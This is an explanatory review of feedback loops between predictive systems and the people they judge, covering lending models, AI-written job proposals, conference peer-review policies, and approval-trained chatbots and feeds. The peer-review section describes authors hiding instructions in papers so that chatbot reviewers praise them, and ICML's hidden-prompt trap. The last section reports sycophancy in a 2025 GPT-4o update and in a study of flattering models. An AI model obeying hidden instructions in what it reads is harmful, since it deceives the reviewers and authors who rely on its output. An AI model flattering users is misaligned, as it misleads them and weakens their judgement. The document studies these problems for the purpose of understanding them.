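The model borrows its dynamics from evolutionary biology, where a strategy spreads if it does better than average. If x is the share of lenders that are lenient, its rate of change is

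r · x(1 − x) · (average payoff from leniency − average payoff from strictness)

and r is how fast lenders adjust compared with applicants. Applicants' strategies spread in the same way, without the r.

Couto and colleagues ran the default version from 8,000 starting mixtures of strategies. Every one ended with only strict lenders, with all the good applicants spending extra and all the bad ones faking. Neither kind of lender treats improvers better than fakers, and faking is cheaper, so improvement dies out. A lenient lender then loses an average of 20 per applicant, while a strict one gains 5 once the good applicants have raised their scores. The strict lenders make no mistakes at all in this outcome. Judged by accuracy alone the system would look perfect, although every good applicant is paying for something unnecessary and no bad applicant has become more able to repay. (The bad applicants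 go on faking to no purpose because the model doesn't let them give up. Couto and colleagues argue that letting them do so would make no difference to anyone else.)

If lenient lenders can detect all faking, 96% of starting points lead to a much better result. Bad applicants can get a loan only by improving, so they improve. Lenient lenders no longer lose money on fakers, so they replace stricter ones, and good applicants can stop spending extra.

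Perfect detection is unrealistic, so the third version adds algorithmic recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to qualify. Strict lenders offer it, accept bad applicants who improve, and still catch those who fake. Lenient lenders remain easy to fool. When the population starts with an even mixture of strategies, it settles with about 65% of lenders strict and all the bad applicants improving, but the good applicants still bear the extra burden. Most starting points lead to similar outcomes.

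Other starting points, with many lenient lenders and improving applicants, lead to cycles. When nearly all lenders are lenient, bad applicants drift back to faking because it usually works. Lenders lose money and some become strict, which makes improvement worthwhile again. But strict lenders turn away good applicants, who have stopped spending extra in these cycles. Leniency then becomes profitable and faking returns. The cycles circle a point where 92% of lenders are lenient and 20% of bad applicants fake. At that point, the 4 an applicant saves by faking instead of improving equals the expected loss from an 8% risk of losing a loan worth 50.

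A lender inside such a cycle would see its losses rise and fall, and might blame the economy or its latest model. The cycles are still better for most people than the default outcome, in which the system settles, because good applicants pay nothing extra and most bad ones improve.

The percentages are shares of the starting points in a grid, so they don't measure how likely each outcome is in a real market. The model also has only two kinds of applicant, while real applicants differ in how far they are from qualifying.

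### Why faster retraining can make matters worse

Couto and colleagues found a case in which lenders who respond to gaming by retraining more often end up worse off. They raised the share of good applicants to 85% and the profit from a repaid loan to 20. With so many good applicants, a second outcome becomes possible in the default version: all lenders are lenient, good applicants spend nothing extra, and every bad applicant fakes successfully. When lenders and applicants adjusted at the same speed, 30% of starting points led to this outcome, compared with 52% when lenders adjusted five times as fast.

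Speed doesn't change which outcomes are possible, but it does affect which one the population reaches. Good applicants start spending extra whenever more than 10% of lenders are strict, because it costs 5 to secure a loan worth 50. Leniency, meanwhile, is profitable for as long as many good applicants haven't yet raised their scores, since strict lenders are turning those people away. (With all the bad applicants faking, the dividing line is about 44% of good applicants.)

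If lenders adjust slowly, good applicants have time to raise their scores, and strict lenders then lose no business by being strict. If lenders adjust quickly, they relax their standards to win the good applicants whom strict rivals are refusing. The share of strict lenders drops below 10%, and good applicants stop spending extra to raise their scores. Any lender that then became strict would lose all the good applicants, so lenders tolerate the faking. They earn an average of 9.5 per applicant, compared with 17 if all of them had stayed strict. The result is worse for lenders and for honesty, but good applicants save the 5 they would have spent.

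Couto and colleagues point out that their result differs from that of Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, who found in 2021 that faster updating by the institution lowered the risk for both sides. The 2021 model had only one institution, so the competition between lenders may explain the difference. The effect of speed seems to depend on the market, and neither result supports a general rule about how often to retrain.

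*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, distinguishes between updating a model and deploying it. A lender can update its model repeatedly without affecting applicants, who respond only when a new version goes into use. Deploying after every small update works well if people respond weakly. If they respond strongly, it is faster to collect more data between deployments and release fewer, better-fitted models, although this takes more data overall.

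Both strategies assume that applicants have finished responding by the time the lender collects its data. If applicants need a year to build savings and the lender retrains every month, most of its records will show people partway through adjusting to models it has already replaced. Researchers have extended the theory to populations that respond gradually. Retraining can still converge in these populations, but only under further limits on how strongly people respond.

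### When a better fit gives a worse result

Trivedi and colleagues also give a formal condition for the self-undermining optimisation they warn of:

∇J_train(π_θ) · ∇J_deploy(π_θ) < 0

J_train is again the policy's reward on the old data, J_deploy is its reward after others have responded, and ∇ gives the direction in which changing θ raises each reward fastest. If the product is negative, the two directions conflict, and a small step in the direction that raises J_train fastest reduces the real reward, J_deploy.

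This can happen at the streaming service if promotion annoys viewers, so that average interest is 1 − 0.75θ. In records from before any promotion, average interest is 1, so the best level appears to be θ = 1, with a profit of 0.5. The actual profit is θ − 1.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0.4. As θ rises from 0.4 to 1, the profit estimated from the old records increases while the actual profit falls, reaching a loss of 0.25 at θ = 1.

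Repeated retraining would repair much of this damage, eventually settling at about 0.57 with a profit of 0.16, not far below the best possible 0.20. Self-undermining optimisation is therefore most dangerous when a company heavily optimises a model on old data and then doesn't retrain it, or when the first deployment does harm that later ones can't reverse.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that a system will be self-undermining if four assumptions hold and the response is strong enough. The first assumption is that everyone else makes their best response to the system, but people often don't know what that is. In the Kenyan phone experiment, participants who couldn't see the formula moved in the direction it rewarded less than half of the time.

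The second assumption is that responses change smoothly with the system's settings. A strict cut-off breaks this by causing sudden jumps in behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues suggest treating people as usually, but not always, choosing the better option, which makes the average response smooth. But people who sometimes choose the worse option aren't making their best response, so this repair weakens the first assumption.

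The third is that the improvement on historical data would carry over to real use if nobody changed their behaviour. This fails if the model has merely memorised its training examples, or if a recession has changed the link between savings and repayment.

The last assumption is that people's adaptations harm whoever deployed the system. This is false when people genuinely improve, as in the bank example. It can also be false in one of Trivedi and colleagues' own examples, in which some car insurers set premiums by monitoring speed, acceleration and braking. If a driver brakes more gently to get a lower premium and this also prevents crashes, the insurer benefits. The assumption also fails in the original streaming example, because promotion made viewers more interested.

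The proof therefore identifies a danger, but only measurements of real systems could show how common it is.

### What is known about real systems

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works and describes several ways in which predictions change outcomes. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, and the larger payments can cause the default. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Retraining on the results of these self-fulfilling predictions would make the model more confident. The hospital's model could be stable and have an excellent record of accuracy even if some of those patients would have survived with treatment.

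Other predictions are self-negating. Hospitals use models to estimate which patients are likely to return soon after discharge, and give extra care to those at high risk. If the care works, these patients stay well and the model's predictions look wrong. Its falling accuracy would then be a sign of success, although in the mortality example rising accuracy could be a sign of harm. A hospital that retrained the model on these patients' records without accounting for the extra care could conclude that such patients were safe, stop helping them, and see them return.

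These cases show convincingly how predictions can change outcomes, but they don't test the theorems about retraining. Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their theorems on lending data with simulated responses, and Couto and colleagues studied lenders only in a mathematical model.

In one of the larger field studies, Perdomo and colleagues examined whether a system that predicts which Wisconsin high-school students will drop out changed those students' outcomes. If schools use the warnings well, students with a high predicted risk should graduate more often than they would have without the warning. The researchers could not rule out that the system had no effect on graduation. Even a clear effect would have established only one link in the feedback loop, because the study did not test whether the system stabilises under repeated retraining.

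One difficulty is separating the effect of a prediction from the reasons for it. A student with poor attendance may get both a high risk score and extra help, and if students with the same record always get the same score, it is hard to tell what effect the score had. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that researchers need records of the predictions as well as the outcomes. It also helps if the predictions are partly random, or fall into a few categories, so that very similar students receive different predictions.

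Testing whether a model is optimal is even harder, because a company has to try models that look worse on its current data. A lender would have to move its cut-off to see how applicants respond, refusing some people it expects to repay or lending to some it expects to default.

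## What institutions do when AI makes their signals of quality cheap

Retraining helps a lender only if its measurements still distinguish good applicants from bad ones. Employers and scientific conferences have partly lost one such measurement since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A carefully written letter or paper used to suggest that the writer had put in time and understood the subject, but AI tools can now produce similar text in seconds. Institutions have responded by looking for other evidence, limiting how much they read, punishing rule-breakers, and allowing AI use under certain conditions.

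### Why a letter can show quality

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an employer can learn from a costly signal, an action that has no value in itself but shows quality because it is cheaper or easier for people who have that quality. In Spence's model, people's efforts to change a measure make it informative, whereas in strategic classification they usually make it less informative.

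Suppose half the freelancers who apply for website jobs are good and half are weak. A good freelancer's work is worth $200 to an employer, and a weak one's is worth $100. Employers can't tell them apart before hiring, and they compete for freelancers, so they pay what they expect the work to be worth. Writing a letter tailored to the job costs a good freelancer $30 worth of time, because they quickly see what the job needs. It would cost a weak one $120.

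If employers pay $200 to anyone who sends a tailored letter and $100 to everyone else, a letter raises a freelancer's pay by $100. Good freelancers gain by writing one and weak freelancers would lose, so only the good ones write. Employers are then right to pay more for a letter, and nobody has a reason to change. The letter separates the two groups completely as long as

cost to a good freelancer < extra pay for a letter < cost to a weak freelancer

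Now suppose an AI tool halves both costs, to $15 and $60. If employers kept paying $200, every weak freelancer would send a letter too. As more of them do, a letter becomes weaker evidence and employers pay less for it. This stops when two thirds of the weak freelancers send letters and a letter earns $160, because a weak freelancer then gains nothing by writing one. If the tool improves until a letter costs anyone $1, everyone sends one.

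| Cost of a letter (good, weak) | Who writes | Pay with a letter | Good freelancer keeps | Weak freelancer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30, $120 | Good only | $200 | $170 | $100 |
| $15, $60 | All good, two thirds of weak | $160 | $145 | $100 |
| $1, $1 | Everyone | $150 | $149 | $149 |

The letter loses much of its value well before writing one takes no effort. In the last row, employers learn nothing from it, but freelancers still have to send one because employers would take a missing letter as a sign of a weak applicant.

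The total that freelancers keep is highest in the last row. Everyone gets hired in this example, so writing the old letters took time without changing how much work got done. Losing the signal does more damage when it matters who gets which job. An employer with one job to fill and no way to choose between applicants would get work worth $150 on average, instead of $200.

### Proposals on Freelancer.com

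Two studies of Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, tested whether this happens in practice. Freelancers there apply with a written proposal and a price, called a bid. In April 2023 the site gave its paying members a tool that writes a proposal from the job description in one click. Employers can't see who has used it.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) analysed about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and the 2.7 million applications they attracted. They used a language model to score the proposals on nine questions, such as whether the freelancer had read the details of the job and understood its purpose. Answers about tailoring to the job counted double, and a proposal that nearly copied another by the same freelancer got no points for tailoring.

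Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same difference was worth $14.85. Bids for these jobs ranged from $30 to $250.

The researchers also used clicks on the site to estimate how long each freelancer spent reading the job post and writing the proposal. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half, and people who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals, even when comparing proposals by the same person. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer scored slightly lower. Proposals written with the tool averaged 11.88 out of 18, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT.

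Before ChatGPT, a high score also predicted that a freelancer who got the job would finish it and earn a five-star rating. Afterwards the score no longer predicted either, but the time spent on the proposal still did. Careful applicants were apparently still better workers, but employers could no longer recognise them by their writing. Scores varied more than before, so the cause wasn't that all proposals had started to look alike.

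Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the AI tool using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between a proposal and the job post. Access to the tool depended on a freelancer's membership plan, so they could compare changes among freelancers with and without access. Using the tool raised tailoring by an estimated 1.31 standard deviations. Freelancers who had written generic proposals improved the most, which narrowed the gap in tailoring that employers had been relying on.

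After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (an employer starting a private chat with an applicant) fell by 52%. It fell by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for those written without it. Some of the latter may have been written with ChatGPT, but the result suggests that people who still wrote their own proposals also got less credit for them. Employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like.

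Employers turned to freelancers' work histories instead. The correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%. Galdin and Silbert's estimates also suggest that employers gave reputation more weight. A score one standard deviation higher was worth as much as a $27.96 cut in the bid before ChatGPT, and as much as a $46.24 cut by 2024.

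A work history is harder to fake than a letter, but nobody has one before their first job. Cui and colleagues warn that the change may favour established freelancers over newcomers. There is still little evidence for this. In Galdin and Silbert's data, people who had never been hired on the site rose from 13% to 21% of applications, and from 8% to 15% of the applications that employers probably looked at. Employers therefore probably still looked at newcomers' applications, although they may have been less willing to hire them.

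### A simulated market without proposals

Nobody observed freelancers' ability directly, so these measurements don't show whether employers ended up hiring worse freelancers. Galdin and Silbert estimated this with a simulation. They built a version of Spence's model in which more able freelancers find it easier to put effort into a proposal, and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. This let them infer each freelancer's ability and cost of doing the job from their effort and bid. They then removed the proposals from the model and worked out how freelancers would bid and whom employers would hire.

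In the simulated market, employers hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Without proposals, freelancers have to compete more on price. More able freelancers tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they could earn more elsewhere, so they can't cut their bids as far. Employers also have little other evidence of ability, since the characteristics they can see, including reputation, account for only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability.

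In the simulation, average wages fell by 5% and freelancers' total gains from the market fell by 4%. Employers' gains rose by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for less able workers. If that is right, employers have little financial reason to pay for a better way of identifying able freelancers, even though those freelancers would benefit from one.

Cui and colleagues looked for changes of this kind in the real market and found none. The shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project stayed about the same after the tool's launch, as did bids and wages. The two results are compatible because the simulation removed proposals completely, while real employers still gave them some weight. Cui and colleagues had only about five months of data after the launch and describe their finding as preliminary. Even with stable hiring rates, different workers could be getting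 the jobs.

The 19% and 14% are therefore better read as estimates of how much employers once learned from proposals than of what AI has done to the site. They also depend on the assumption that a proposal's value lies in the effort behind it. An earlier experiment by Emma Wiles and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that assumption. When jobseekers were given software that improved their writing, though not generative AI, employers hired more of them and were no less satisfied afterwards. Clearer writing may have helped those employers see what applicants could do. AI may do the same where applicants mainly want to explain which jobs suit them, but this is less likely on a crowded site, where nearly everyone has a reason to sound like the best candidate.

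Freelancer.com may also be a mild case, because employers there could still check freelancers' public records of past work. A school-leaver applying for a first job or a student applying to university may have no comparable record.

### Cheap papers and cheap reviews

Researchers submit papers to scientific conferences, and other researchers review them to help the organisers decide which to accept. In computer science, an accepted conference paper can decide who gets a job or a grant, so researchers have strong reasons to submit more papers. Reviewers are usually unpaid and have strong reasons to save time.

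*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, from the Symposium on Theory of Computing, reports that submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* points out that much of the field's growth came before AI could do a substantial part of the research. But it says that people can now generate "paper-shaped objects" on subjects they don't understand, and can't check whether the claims are true.

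ICLR's rules for 2026 allowed authors and reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. After complaints about AI-written papers and poor reviews, the organisers announced that they would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use, and might also reject papers submitted by reviewers who posted false claims or invented references. They used AI detectors only to decide which papers to check. Because detectors can wrongly flag papers, a senior reviewer had to find concrete evidence, such as a reference that didn't exist, before the organisers would act. This requirement protects honest authors, but it takes up the time of experts who are already in short supply, and it misses AI-written work that contains no obvious mistakes.

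In 2025, some researchers were found to have hidden messages in their papers telling AI systems to write favourable reviews. The messages were aimed at reviewers who gave papers to a chatbot. A person reading the page would normally not see them, but a chatbot would read them along with the rest of the text, so a reviewer who let the chatbot judge the paper could submit the favourable verdict the author had asked for.

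The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made authors answerable for such tricks. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that hidden instructions, low-quality AI-generated papers, or many small variations on one paper could lead ICML to reject every paper by any of the authors involved, including co-authors who knew nothing about it. The organisers wanted the heads of research groups, who often put their names on many papers, to check their groups' submissions.

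### ICML's two policies and its trap

ICML 2026 has two policies on reviewers' use of language models, to avoid a single rule that many reviewers would ignore (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). Policy A bans all use of language models in reviewing. Policy B lets reviewers use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish a review, but not to judge the paper or write the review.

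The organisers had surveyed 500 past reviewers, but only 74 replied, so the shares are rough. About 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. Around 40% also said that a ban on AI help with writing would hamper them and that they might stop reviewing. Authors split roughly in half over whether to allow AI to be used on their papers.

Authors who insisted on Policy A had to be willing to follow it in their own reviewing. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine, so anyone who broke the ban had agreed to it beforehand.

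To enforce the ban, ICML turned the authors' trick on the reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how it worked:

1. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF file telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews written under Policy A for the phrases.
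4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

The search identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. ICML required one author of each submitted paper to be named as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 had this role. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions.

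The organisers calculated a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged any of the reviews written under Policy A. The chance of picking any particular pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer who had never used AI would almost never include both.

That figure doesn't measure how many violations the method missed. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most language models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. A reviewer could also remove the phrases or put the AI's points into their own words. The method was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period, so the organisers think it may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who pasted in a paper and copied out the AI's answer.

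The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, a total that includes reviews by people whom ICML allowed to use AI. The share must have been higher among reviews by people who had promised not to use it. The organisers stress that they didn't judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, so some of the deleted reviews may have been sound.

The penalties also affected people who hadn't broken the rule. A reviewer's co-authors lost their paper, whether or not they knew how the reviewer had worked. Other authors lost a review of their paper, and the organisers had to look for replacements. The remaining 108 reviewers had broken the same rule as the 398, but had no paper in this arrangement for ICML to reject.

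Public objections grew when another large AI conference, NeurIPS, used hidden instructions later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, who argues that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Auer found the hidden text when he converted a paper to a Word document. He assumed its authors had planted it and at first rejected the paper. He changed his mind only when he saw the same thing in another paper. NeurIPS has told reviewers who ask about the text not to penalise the papers, but reviewers who don't ask may still do so.

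Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review untouched. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, replies that researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews copied from a chatbot. The risk of a false rejection, like the one Auer nearly made, seems the most serious of these objections because it would harm authors who have done nothing wrong. Organisers could largely prevent such rejections by telling all reviewers about the hidden text, but this would also warn those who planned to use AI.

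### Rationing places and permitting AI

A trap can catch careless reviewers, but it doesn't reduce the number of papers. ICLR introduced limits on submissions for 2027. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, and people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field may submit only one paper without a co-author who is qualified to review.

ICLR's organisers justify the second limit with data from the previous year. About 20% of submissions took up reviewers' time but had no author who served as a reviewer. The organisers rejected a quarter of these papers without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. But they also describe many of these papers as excellent. The limit uses an author's record as a proxy for a paper's quality, much as employers on Freelancer.com rely on work histories, and both can hold back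 good newcomers.

The organisers acknowledge that the limits will also constrain established researchers from other fields and junior researchers with several good papers waiting. They also expect some people to game the rules. A newcomer can escape the one-paper limit by adding a qualified reviewer as a co-author, so reviewers could now sell their co-authorship. The 20-paper limit exists partly to stop anyone from doing this on a very large scale. It affects few people otherwise, since fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers the year before.

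Other conferences have relaxed their rules on AI. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned AI-generated text from its 2026 papers, except for disclosed help with grammar, formatting and fluency. Authors may now use AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility for the work (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). This spares honest authors from competing against people who secretly ignore a ban. But it doesn't reduce the number of papers, and reviewers still have to find out whether an author understands what the AI wrote.

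### Asking authors to explain themselves

STOC's organisers addressed that last problem in the call for papers for STOC 2027. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. Each person may be an author of at most five submissions. Authors must give their names, which reverses a move towards anonymous submission that STOC made in 2023. They must also post their papers publicly and record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work.

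The STOC video is an attempt to create a new signal of quality, one that is hard to produce without understanding the proof. Someone who understands a proof can explain it with a few slides, while someone who got it from a chatbot would have to learn the subject first. STOC's instructions let authors use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author must give the talk on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, so authors do most of the extra work.

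In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow welcomes the extra effort this demands, but worries about researchers who aren't native English speakers and about reviewers' unconscious biases. The call for papers describes the written submission as "the primary object of review", but the later instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. A good mathematician who speaks hesitantly could fail a test meant to catch people who don't understand their own work.

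Fortnow also expects the five-paper limit to hurt some students whose advisers write many papers. Public posting makes authors take responsibility for finished work and lets reviewers consult AI without breaching confidentiality. But Fortnow thinks it may lead some authors to hold papers back until they have worked out the next result, or to use AI to reach that result first. If reviewers can see authors' names but can't tell much from the writing, they may also give more weight to reputation, which would resemble the change on Freelancer.com.

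The table compares the four kinds of response.

| Response | Example | Who bears much of the cost | How people can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute a signal | STOC's videos | Authors who are less fluent in English | Rehearse a script written by AI |
| Ration | ICLR's one-paper limit | Newcomers with several good papers | Add a qualified reviewer as a co-author |
| Punish | ICML's rejected papers | Co-authors of the reviewers it catches | Reword the AI's review |
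| Permit | FAccT's disclosure rule | Reviewers, who have to check more text | Leave out the disclosure |

Of these responses, only replacing the signal gives an institution new information about quality, and it works only while the new signal is hard to fake. Fortnow notes that AI could already generate a video of an author explaining a paper, but that this would be too expensive for now. If the cost falls, STOC may have to replace videos with live questions, which would take much more of the reviewers' time.

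STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before 2027. Its organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 that year, or perhaps many more without the new rules. The public list for 2027 had 1,665 papers, about 17 for each of the 99 programme committee members.

This doesn't prove that the rules failed, because nobody knows how many papers STOC would have received without them. A limit of five papers per author can do little if the growth comes from many people submitting one or two each. The list also predates the 16 November video deadline, after which STOC treats any paper without a video as withdrawn. The number of papers withdrawn then will give a first indication of how many authors were willing to submit a paper but not to explain it, although some will have withdrawn for other reasons.

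## How systems that learn from users' approval change their users

Conference organisers can look for a new signal of quality once they see that the old one has failed. Companies that run chatbots and social media feeds may find such a failure harder to notice, because one of their main signals is whether users like what they get. If a system changes what its users like, their approval can rise while its output gets worse.

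### From a thumbs-up to a new model

A chatbot starts as a model trained to predict text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains the model on examples of ideal answers and finishes with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it, which OpenAI can estimate from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

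Imagine that a man skips a friend's wedding to watch a football match, then asks a chatbot whether he did the right thing. A candid answer would advise him to apologise, while a flattering one would praise him for putting his own needs first. Suppose the company scores answers by

reward = quality + w × approval

where approval is the share of users who click thumbs-up and w is the weight the company gives it. The company's other signals put quality at 0.8 for the candid answer and 0.6 for the flattering one. At first, 50% of users approve of candid answers and 75% approve of flattering ones.

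| Stage | Weight w | Approval of candid answers | Reward for candour | Reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.7 | 50% | 1.15 | 1.125 |
| Company raises the weight | 0.9 | 50% | 1.25 | 1.275 |
| Company restores the old weight | 0.7 | 40% | 1.08 | 1.125 |

Training favours candour until the company raises the weight on users' approval and gets a flattering model. After a few months with that model, users have less patience for criticism, and only 40% approve of candid answers. The company then returns to the old weight, but training still favours flattery because the users have changed.

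The system therefore partly shapes the preferences that are measured. The 40% figure reflects how people react to candour after months of using a flattering model, and other users might have answered differently. If the company keeps retraining on such ratings, it can settle on the flattering model, because that model best fits the opinions of people it has flattered.

The example assumes that people get used to flattery. They might get tired of it instead, and their ratings would then push the model back towards candour.

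### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them too much. It also encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

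*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company's second account, on 2 May, said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

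This resembles the raised weight in the wedding example, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports a test that removed the changes one at a time, so the new signal may not have been the main cause.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before release, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

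The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the problem. It relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the signal OpenAI had just added to training, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. The experts could notice the problem because they judged the answers by a different standard.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in personal advice than in help with computer code, so this change in use had made an old weakness more serious.

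### Why people rate flattery highly

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models flatter people and how the flattery affects them. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them posts where the forum had decided that the poster was. On average, 11 leading models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included forging a former supervisor's signature.

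The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove. Participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

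In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

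People still preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated the replies' quality 9% to 15% higher, trusted the source more, and rated their own likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. Some called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair". Participants who thought an AI had written a reply rated it lower than those who thought a person had, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling AI advice may therefore do little to protect people from flattery.

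The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism making people reconsider. Cheng and colleagues also measured only what people intended to do after one session, not whether they later apologised or came back.

They argue that training on users' satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, and that developers have little reason to stop this because it keeps people using their products. The experiments support the parts of this argument about users, but they didn't involve retraining any model on the participants' ratings. The claim that such training makes models more sycophantic therefore depends on other evidence, such as OpenAI's account of GPT-4o.

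### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies usually infer approval from behaviour. In 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or look at it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this gave people what they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet.

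The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. The political ones were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's (0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets, so a company that learned only from engagement would have concluded that its users were satisfied.

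Asking people what they want has its own drawbacks. When the researchers ranked the same tweets by users' answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. When a user had rated several tweets equally, a modified version put those without such hostility first. This greatly reduced the hostility without narrowing the range of views, although the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

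The algorithm affects both measures. People tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so past recommendations also affect the chronological feed. If angry tweets get more attention, people may learn to write more of them, and the effect could then grow. But in experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months, changing the ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. Those experiments couldn't measure whether people write differently when an algorithm rewards anger across a whole site. The Twitter results are good evidence that what people engage with differs from what they say they want, but much weaker evidence that ranking has a lasting effect on their politics.

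### How a small bias grows

A system can also change how people judge things even when nobody is rating the system. For *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot briefly showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

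The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups. A model can do this because guessing the more common answer improves its accuracy when the data are noisy. When the researchers trained the model on completely random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time, which is the best a model can do with such labels.

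New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. They gave their own answer, saw a second answer, and could then change theirs. The researchers varied whether the second answer came from the AI or from other people, and what they told participants about it. The table shows how often participants answered "more sad" before seeing the second answer.

| Source of the other answers | What participants believed | First block | Last block |
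|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Person | No significant change | No significant change |

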